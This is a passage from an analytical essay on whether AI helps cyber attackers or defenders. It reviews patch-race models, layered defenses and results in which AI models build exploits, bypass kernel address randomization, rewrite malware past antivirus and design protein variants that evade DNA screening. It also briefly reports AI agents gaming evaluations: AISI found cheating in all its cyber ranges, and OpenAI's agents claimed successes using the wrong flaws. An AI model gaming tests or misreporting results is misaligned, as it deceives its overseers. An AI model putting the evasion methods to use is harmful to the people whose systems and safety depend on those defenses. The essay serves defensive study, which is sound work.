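Attackers and defenders don't search for flaws independently, especially if they use the same AI models. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that overlap in what they find helps the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none to use against an up-to-date machine. Neglected machines would be no safer, so at *s* = 0.9 the average would still be 27.

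Fixes also reveal the flaws they close. Schneier's post *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was out. If every fix reveals its flaw to the attacker, then at *s* = 0.5 he knows 75 flaws instead of 50. All 75 work on neglected machines, so the defender's discoveries have made those machines less safe.

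New code also adds flaws, so the defender never finishes. If a program gains ten flaws a month and each stays open for three months, 30 are open at any time. If AI doubles the number of new flaws and halves the time each stays open, there are still 30. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that attackers gather around a flaw for as long as it stays open, which leads to a stricter condition. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they fix them, so fast discovery can't make up for slow repair.

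Spending on repair also does well in other models. In the game simulated in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender chooses how much to spend and an attacker responds. When attacks were cheapest, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into faster response and none into finding flaws. Her total cost was 4.10 units, against 6.57 for a defender who could improve only discovery. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race between patches and attacks on ordinary computers. According to a summary by CSET, the authors' research center at Georgetown University, 30% more systems than today would be exposed after 100 days if both patches and attacks took no time to write. People would presumably still have to install the patches. Installing them five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed flaws by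 about a quarter.

The 100-flaw model also assumes that a defender can afford to search everything. Withers (2025) doubts this in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank CNAS, because the strongest AI models need a lot of computation. A defender may be unable to run them on all of its systems, while an attacker can afford to run them on one. If a defender can pay for a thorough search of only a tenth of its code, its coverage of the hardest flaws stays at a tenth however good the search becomes, which would keep it on the side of the curve where growth helps the attacker. If the price of a given capability keeps falling, as Toner describes, the defender's coverage will grow, though perhaps only after attackers have used the same capability for a while.

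### The weakest path, and layers

A system is only as strong as the easiest way to break in, as with the phone whose owner types the PIN in view. If the routes take effort *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, breaking the system takes min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …). A company might encrypt its files with a cipher nobody can break but run a help desk that resets passwords for callers who sound convincing. An attacker could then break in with an afternoon on the phone, and a longer key would not help. Stricter help desk rules would make breaking in harder, but only until some other route became the easiest. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in 2010 that cryptography is "singularly ill-suited" to the main problems of network security, such as worms, identity theft and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic.

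Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a defense covering a whole border is much more than twice as good as one covering half of it. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that covered part of the eastern border but not the border with Belgium. The Germans took advantage of the gap in 1940.

Layers work differently because the attacker has to get past all of them. The table pairs a robust defense that fails once in a thousand attempts with a sensitive one whose failure rate climbs from 5% to 100%. It gives the attacker's chance of success when beating either defense is enough and when the attacker must beat both, assuming the defenses fail independently.

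| Robust defense fails | Sensitive defense fails | Attacker may choose which to beat | Attacker must beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

If the two defenses guard separate routes, the sensitive one decides the outcome and the robust one is wasted. If they are layered, both contribute, and the robust one limits the damage when the sensitive one collapses. The effort of breaking each layer also adds up, so an attacker who needs a week for one layer and a year for the other needs a year and a week in total.

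Protection is less lasting if every layer is sensitive to the attacker's skill, as with the five people whom a persuasive AI must win over. Four layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in 10,000, but if a better attacker beats each layer half the time, one in 16 gets through. Adding layers also uses money that could have made the existing ones harder. In an example in *Defense in Depth* (2019), a breach was least likely when a fixed budget was spent on a modest number of medium-hard defenses, rather than on more, weaker ones or fewer, harder ones.

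Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, recommend layers of protection for equipment that is hard to patch. They would put a thermostat or an industrial controller behind a restrictive firewall that is constantly updated. The firewall has to be the only way in, and part of the protection still depends on how quickly its owner patches it.

### Organizations that adopt defenses late

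Many real organizations resemble the 30% of machines that skip fixes. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025), Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organizations. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

Even a large company can fail to patch a known flaw. In March 2017 the maintainers of a software component used by Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, announced a serious flaw. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in that May and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice them. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, but Equifax had not acted on either recommendation. Also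 in 2017, the WannaCry attack infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months before.

Like Ee and Kraprayoon, Murphy and Stone think such organizations got by because skilled attackers were scarce. They add that some of those attackers feared arrest. AI could do much of an attacker's work, coach untrained people, and remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers.

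Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which growth favors the defender, requires a defender who invests as the threat rises. Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations don't invest until they have been attacked, and then need years to catch up. They acknowledge that AI will help defenders too. An automatic inventory would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so fitting such tools takes time and staff that these companies lack.

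The paper is a forecast. Equifax and WannaCry show the damage slow patching can do but not how often such damage occurs, and the survey asked about companies' policies rather than how fast they patch. The paper's strongest argument is for the narrower point that the average defender matters less than the slowest ones. It also suggests that defenses built into a product may help these slow defenders more than tools they must run themselves.

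### Whether attackers were ever short of flaws

Joshua Saxe, who has long worked in computer security, thinks that finding more flaws changes little for attackers. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he writes that testers hired to break into the companies he worked for succeeded alarmingly often, long before modern AI. He argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused a surge in breaches, and he sees none. He concludes that defenders gain more than attackers from capable models and should have wide access to them.

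The 100-flaw model supports part of this. At *s* = 0.05, the attacker has only about five unfixed flaws on average but a 99% chance of having at least one. Raising *s* to 0.5 gives the attacker five times as many flaws but hardly changes the chance of getting in.

Murphy and Stone accept the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think attackers have been short of labor, not flaws. If 1,000 companies are vulnerable and criminals have time to attack only 50 a year, more flaws leave the number attacked at 50, but AI agents that do the criminals' work could raise it to 1,000. Saxe's argument therefore counters the fear of more flaws but not the fear of more attackers. Mythos Preview raises both concerns, since it finds flaws and turns them into working attacks without expert guidance.

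The missing surge is also weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. Observed increases in frequency might reflect AI or better detection. The report came out before Mythos Preview. Saxe wrote after Mythos Preview, but he gives his impression of the field, not a count. Criminals may also take time to adopt new tools.

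Flaws are probably scarce in some well-defended products, whose makers search hard for them and whose updates reach most users quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in its Firefox browser using Mythos, and Schneier notes that attackers can never use those again. Schneier and Raghavan expect the winner to be "the defense eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and major internet services. They expect patches to come too slowly for cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks.

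## Experiments: AI attackers against hardened software

Forecasts like these depend partly on how much better an abler attacker does against hardened software. AI companies measure this by giving an old and a new model the same flaws in the same program, so that little changes except the attacker's ability. If the new model breaks in far more often, the defense is capability-sensitive over that range of ability. Anthropic has published many of these tests on its own models, so outside checks matter.

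### The same flaws, a stronger attacker

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to give an attacker some ability, such as control of the machine. Writing one is often harder than finding the flaw, because modern software has protections that limit the damage a single flaw can do.

Carlini and colleagues started from flaws that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred tries, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports 250 runs, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, which gives Mythos Preview a success rate of 72%, compared with about 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

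The comparison is loose because the older model's attempts did not follow a fixed procedure. The exploits also ran against a test program without the browser's sandbox, which restricts what a page's code can do even after an attacker has taken control of it. The 72% therefore measures skill at one stage of a browser attack, not the chance of taking over a visitor's computer. Mythos Preview did write one exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, which shows that the sandboxes can fail but not how often they do.

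Two later studies from the same company added targets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two collections of known flaws that university researchers had assembled. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security patches and asked them to work back to an exploit.

| Study | Target | Protections during the test | Earlier models | Mythos Preview |
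|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Firefox's script engine | No browser sandbox | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred tries | 181 in 250 tries |
| Cheng and colleagues | 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's script engine | V8's own sandbox on | 0 in the same setup | 21 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 898 flaws in many programs | Off | Opus 4.6: 15 | 157 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 18 Firefox patches | No browser sandbox | Opus 4.8: 2 | 8 |
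| Xiao and colleagues | 21 Windows kernel patches | Kernel protections on | Opus 4.8: 0 | 8 |

The V8 result is the most informative about defenses. V8's sandbox walls off the memory that holds a page's data, so a flaw there doesn't give access to the rest of the browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, and those since Opus 4.6 gained some control inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out. One other model took over the engine for 2 of the 41 flaws, with the help of proprietary software built around it. Testing the sandbox against February's best models would probably have shown no failures, but by May one model was getting past it about half the time.

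Results from the collection of 898 flaws are less informative about defenses, because the protections were off and each attempt had only two hours. Some of the flaws also can't be turned into a takeover. The collection's creators told the research group Epoch AI that 60% to 70% can, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of those.

Mythos Preview took control of 226 targets in that test, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Those 69 takeovers were graded as failures, but they are worse for the software's owner than the others because fixing the flaw under test would not have stopped them.

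Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the scores came from AI companies or benchmark creators, so the analysis checks Anthropic's interpretation more than its data. Epoch AI is much less sure that the model is better at finding flaws. Companies with access to it reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but they also spent far more on the search.

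By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and its lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model did better than those. The 100-flaw model predicts this result for a program whose defenders search hard. The result doesn't rule out flaws that Mythos Preview can't find but a later model could.

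### Linux from the inside and from the outside

Linux runs most of the internet's servers, and its kernel has several layers of protection against exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested the kernel from two positions. In one, the attacker has an ordinary account on the machine and wants root access, which gives full control of it. In the other, the attacker can only send traffic to the machine over a network.

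Mythos Preview succeeded repeatedly when attacking from an ordinary account. A single flaw usually permits one forbidden action, such as reading or changing part of the kernel's memory, which is not much use alone. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of the model combining two, three or sometimes four flaws into one attack. They also gave it 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of those. In a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs, so memory helped it somewhat.

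The model found many flaws it could trigger from the network, but after several thousand scans it could exploit none of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defenses. A plausible reason for the difference is that someone with an account can run programs on the machine, observe the results and adjust, while an outsider sees only what the machine sends back.

FreeBSD, another operating system, did worse. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in it and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server that shares files in a certain way. The older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance. FreeBSD doesn't randomize where its kernel sits in memory, and a check that often catches this kind of flaw didn't cover the affected code. The comparison with Linux isn't controlled, since the flaws were different,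 but it suggests that Linux's protections partly explain why it did better.

The Linux result shows resistance to one model on a limited budget. Suppose 3,000 scans were each an independent, serious attempt and none succeeded. The true success rate could still be about one in 1,000, and at that rate an attacker who ran 100,000 scans would expect about 100 successes. The scans probably weren't independent, which makes the evidence weaker.

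OpenAI has since run a much larger test in which the attacker starts with an ordinary user's access. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's agents found and wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws that each let an ordinary user gain root access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the target machines ran a common version of Linux with its standard protections on. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. The agents used ten techniques that were new to the outside experts OpenAI consulted.

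Earlier OpenAI models produced far fewer such exploits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports about 24 from GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports 166 from GPT-5.6 Sol in July, for $513,690. OpenAI spent more than twice as much in October, which explains part of the increase. Higher spending doesn't explain why the cost per exploit fell from about $3,100 to $1,279.

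These are OpenAI's own figures. In an early run, its agents reported 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. The agents looked only at the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code, so the run didn't test whether a newer model could now get in from the network.

OpenAI concludes that defenders should assume a well-funded attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches can get root access. On such a machine, the separation between users no longer protects much. On up-to-date machines, the result may help defenders, since they can fix every reported flaw. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds as writing in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports,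 "and that sounds lovely if true".

### Is address randomization a barrier?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenses that rely on friction to weaken against models like Mythos Preview, but they expect hard barriers to stay useful. One of their two examples of a hard barrier is kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR).

KASLR puts the kernel's code and data in a random place in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can use a flaw to change memory doesn't know where to make the change. If there are 500 possible places and a wrong guess crashes the machine, an attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding. On this description KASLR is a barrier, because no amount of skill improves a blind guess.

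But in Carlini and colleagues' own examples, Mythos Preview got around address randomization without having to guess the address. It used one flaw to read memory and learn the address, then another to make the change. It also found a place where the kernel exposes one of its addresses by design.

In the notation ε + δ(*c*), KASLR keeps ε, the chance of a correct guess, at 1/500 in this example, while δ is the chance that the attacker finds a leak. If δ is 1%, the attack succeeds about 1.2% of the time. If a better attacker finds a leak 90% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time, even though ε is unchanged. OpenAI's October run demonstrated 291 information leaks in Linux. Not every leak reveals a useful address, but with that many found, leaks don't seem scarce.

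Anthropic's label has some merit. KASLR defeats an attacker who has only one flaw, and an outsider has fewer ways to find a leak than someone with an account. KASLR may be one of the layers that held in the network test, although Carlini and colleagues don't say which layers did. Against an attacker with an account, it works more like friction, because it adds one more flaw to find. The same defense can therefore belong in either category, depending on whether the attacker starts with an account.

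Their other example, W^X, is a rule that a piece of memory can be changed or run as code, but not both. It stops attackers from writing their own code into memory and running it. Attackers have long gotten around this by stringing together pieces of code already in memory, as Mythos Preview did in FreeBSD. An attacker can gain control without breaking the rule, because the rule blocks only one way of doing so.

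These cases suggest judging a barrier by how much has to go right for its assumption to hold. KASLR depends on a kernel of more than 40 million lines having no leak that an attacker can reach. The proofs about seL4 cover about 10,000 lines, and its developers publish a short list of what the proofs leave out. An able attacker will try to break the assumptions behind both defenses, but defenders have a much better chance of checking seL4's. But seL4 does far less than Linux, and the rest of a working system still has to run on top of it.

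Xiao and colleagues recommend protections that make a whole class of exploits unusable. One is the hardware shadow stack, in which the processor keeps its own record of where a program should return. This makes it harder for attackers to reuse existing code. They add that this can't block every route of attack.

### A flaw in memory-safe code

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, the software that lets one physical computer run several separate virtual ones. Cloud companies use these monitors to isolate their customers from one another. The flaw let a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, which the monitor is supposed to prevent.

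The flaw was in code that the programmers had exempted from the language's protection. Carlini and colleagues write that a monitor can't avoid such code, because it has to give the hardware raw memory addresses.

Mythos Preview couldn't turn the flaw into a takeover of the host, but an attacker could easily use it to crash the host. Anthropic didn't name the program because its maintainers had not yet fixed the flaw. Instead, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report so that outsiders could later confirm that the report existed, but they could not yet judge its contents.

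One flaw doesn't show how common such flaws are, and Carlini and colleagues searched mostly in programs written in older languages. The case does show where an abler attacker will look. If 2% of a 100,000-line program is exempt, attackers and reviewers both have 2,000 lines to study. Reviewing 2,000 lines is realistic, whereas the same program in an older language would need a review of all 100,000.

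Memory safety also doesn't prevent errors in a program's logic. Mythos Preview found such errors in web applications, where they let people log in without a password or make themselves administrators.

### Patches against the clock

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox for their patch study because it is close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself and needs only a restart from the user. But Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before they reach users, and for the patches in the study the median delay was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

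For Windows, the model worked without source code, using only the program before and after the patch, some standard analysis of both, and Microsoft's short public notice. Each of its eight exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an attack. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" ones to gain full control. The ratings are based on the effort a human researcher would need, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change.

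They use Microsoft's automatic update service as an example of fairly quick patching. It takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart on day 11. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws, so a company that finished patching in 11 days was usually safe. If attackers can write an exploit in half a day, the same company is exposed for more than ten days.

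The study covers one step of an attack. Criminals still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. The model failed to produce an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows ones, although it had only three attempts in most stages.

A test by the security company Hacktron shows that friction can still stop weaker models. In October 2026, the company studied a serious flaw in PHP, the language used by roughly 69% of websites whose programming language is known. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, which are openly available, failed, one after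 more than 20 hours.

Days after the flaw became public, there was plenty of scanning but no convincing evidence of large-scale attacks. Hacktron attributes this partly to the need to adapt the attack to each server, which takes a skilled person or a strong model. It also mentions that stolen data is hard to sell, that criminals fear prison, and that the companies behind the strongest models restrict and monitor their use. The test can't separate these explanations because it involved only one target, and it comes from a company that sells security services.

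If the weakness of open models is what has held attackers back, that protection may not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Simulated networks

AISI also tests whether models can complete attacks that take many steps. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, places a model inside one and gives it a goal. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

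In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

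The other range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish it because it got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so we can't infer much from that failure about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts, which is some evidence against relying on the unfamiliarity of industrial systems to keep attackers out.

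Neither network had defensive software or staff watching for intruders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. They also started with access that a real attacker would have to obtain first. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. However, the models were still improving when they reached AISI's limit on computation, so an attacker who could afford more computation might get better results.

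AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This makes success rates harder to interpret, because a shortcut through a simulation helps a real attacker only if the real network has the same shortcut.

The Institute has said that it will add monitoring and live response to its ranges, but its blog listed no results from such tests by late November 2026. These defenses could greatly lower attackers' success rates. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each step, only 19% of attackers would get through 32 steps unnoticed, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 1 in 10. If a quieter attacker cut the chance of detection to 1% a step, the success rate would rise to more than 4 in 10.

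## Experiments: AI against detectors and human judgment

Staff watching AISI's simulated networks would have lowered the models' success rates only if they had recognized the intruder. Many other defenses also fail when an attack passes for something harmless. An antivirus program has to recognize a malicious file, a DNA supplier has to recognize a dangerous order, and an employee has to recognize a fraudulent phone call, sometimes within seconds.

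### Signatures and how attackers search for a way past them

When an antivirus company finds a new malicious program, it looks for a distinctive pattern in it, such as a run of bytes that no ordinary program contains. It adds this pattern, called a signature, to a list that its customers' computers check files against. A long, exact signature almost never flags a harmless file, but a small change to the malicious program can break the match. A looser signature survives more changes but flags more harmless files, and it is still based on programs the company has already seen.

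Attackers can buy antivirus software, scan their own program with it, and keep changing the program until the scan comes back clean. The antivirus company doesn't see the failed tries. As with the impostors and the guard, the chance of success grows with *n*, here the number of working variants tried, and *q*, the chance that each one passes. At *q* = 1%, 100 variants give a 63% chance that at least one passes, and 500 give 99%. The same is true of any detector that an attacker can use freely, including one built on AI, and the search fails only if no working variant can pass. AI can raise *n* by making variants easier to write, and *q* by writing better ones.

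Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no detector can be right about every program. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does harm only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong about that program either way. The proof doesn't show how often real detectors fail, which has to be measured by experiment. A computer that runs only programs on an approved list avoids the problem, though someone still has to judge which programs to approve.

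### Malware that AI rewrote

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite parts of ten known malicious programs. The results were submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past dozens of antivirus products and reports how many flag it. For five of the ten programs, every rewritten version had a lower detection rate than the original. Dexter's rate fell from 83.0% to an average of 72.2%. Predator's average hardly changed, and Conti's rate stayed near its original 65.3% apart from a few large drops. Some rewrites made a program easier to detect.

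These effects are modest, but the averages understate the risk because an attacker can pick the version that does best. Most versions of one program had detection rates between 50% and 58%, but one had a rate of 34.5%.

*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier test with similarly mixed results. In 2024, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write 400 variants of four kinds of malware and tried 160 of them on six antivirus products. Detection varied widely between products, and some variants got past most of the six.

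Both studies predate Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do. They also mainly tested whether products recognize a file. Many products monitor what a program does while it runs as well, and rewriting a program's code doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

### DNA orders and redesigned proteins

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how these companies screen orders. Their software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense. Like a signature scanner with loose patterns, the software can flag a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one already in the database.

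AI design tools weaken that assumption. They can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape as a known dangerous one and might do the same harm. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a test of this in *Science*. They used open-source AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to the technology site heise online.

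Microsoft's page on the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), says only that "thousands" of variants got through. The team then worked with the screening companies to update their software. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous variants. The team's own summary, *The Paraphrase Project*, calls the improvement great, but its size can't be calculated from these figures because the 97% leaves out variants that the researchers considered less dangerous, so the figures from before and after the update cover different groups.

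The variants existed only as computer predictions, and many might not have worked. A later paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), cites laboratory work on harmless proteins which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce variants that both keep their function and escape the updated software. The practical gap may therefore be smaller than 3%.

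The same paper reports a harder test of the updated software. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, one missed many dangerous sequences, and one flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the two weaker tools did better. But the researchers built this test from variants that at least three of the four tools had caught, so it doesn't measure how the tools would do on variants they had missed.

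Detection rates fell as the sequences became less like known ones. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they write that tools able to design working proteins with minimal resemblance to natural ones would make it useless. Current design tools appear largely unable to do that. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly forecasts that screening may prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years but that protein design will gradually undermine it. On this evidence, DNA screening currently works well, but more capable AI could weaken it.

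### Emails, voices and arguments

People who judge messages have no database to update. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. The link was clicked by 12% of those who got generic emails. The rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that AI had researched and written by itself. Groups of about 25 people are too small to rule out a sizable difference between the AI and the experts, but both clearly did better than the generic emails.

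Better phishing emails matter less when an attacker can write to a whole office. If ten employees decide independently, a 12% click rate gives a 72% chance that at least one clicks, and a 54% rate makes it nearly certain. AI may help attackers more by letting people without the skill do expert work. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that criminals with limited programming knowledge used AI to build a phishing service called EvilTokens. It had affected 10,000 organizations in 120 countries when Microsoft and others disrupted it in September 2026, about six months after it started.

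People also have trouble recognizing cloned voices. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners who heard a real voice and its AI clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners asked whether a cloned voice was artificial were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An attacker may also have to persuade a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses. In the second experiment,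 43 of these debaters returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About the same as coached debaters |

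The last row suggests that the AI's advantage comes from its speed and the length of its replies. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, its lead disappeared. A rule that slows a conversation down could therefore remove some of the AI's advantage, but an attacker would still be as persuasive as a coached champion and able to hold thousands of conversations at once.

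The participants were discussing public policy with strangers and had little to lose by changing their minds. An official who guards a key has rules to follow and would face consequences for breaking them, so these results can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI persuades one of Vermeer and Heitzenrater's five approvers. In another of the experiments, people gave up real money, and the AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did. This is a closer comparison because donors had to give something up, but a donation to a well-known charity is a much easier request than a secret key.

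### Reviewers who are short of time

Software companies commonly ask a second programmer to read each change before it goes into the product. This catches mistakes and some deliberately planted flaws. In 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues gave 150 developers code containing security flaws. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the flaws, and also giving them a checklist added no significant benefit. Many evidently had the skill to see the flaws but weren't looking for them.

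*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar effect of attention in reviews of briefs written for a client. Reviewers who were told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who were told the true rate looked something up in all 40. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs in the misinformed group and in none in the other. Every reviewer whose lookup exposed an error corrected it. The reviewers took their instructions from a prompt and were apparently AI models, so the result shows that AI reviewers can become careless too but is only suggestive about people.

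AI also gives reviewers more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If those shares apply to the same two dates, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share checked by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%.

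The share of changes the company undid stayed flat or fell slightly, and the developers' AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes than other work. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are also poor at detecting sabotage, because a company undoes a change when someone notices a problem, and a competent saboteur would write code that works normally until somebody uses the flaw. The study covers one company that welcomed AI, and it didn't test whether reviewers caught specific flaws.

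### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, password or server that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Anyone who touches it sets off an alarm, so the defender doesn't have to know what an attack looks like. AI attackers currently fall for decoys more often than people do. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarizes a June 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and asked which lines were worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time. In an earlier study with the same materials, 47 people fell for them 37% of the time.

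More capable models were not noticeably better at resisting traps. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized traps in 98% of its written reasoning but still took 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, recognized 10% and took 68%. This is evidence against classing decoys as a defense that an abler AI can outpace. However, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. The models also lost nothing by marking a trap, whereas a hacker who triggers an alarm may lose weeks of work.

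The advantage may not last. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that AI attackers identified 19% of decoy servers on their own but 97% when their instructions explained what to look for. Attackers can improve their instructions with almost no effort. Other methods, such as those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky), confuse or trap AI agents by exploiting language models' current biases and memory limits. Developers are working to remove those weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons. Even Horizon3's chief executive told The Straits Times that a capable attacker may recognize a decoy.

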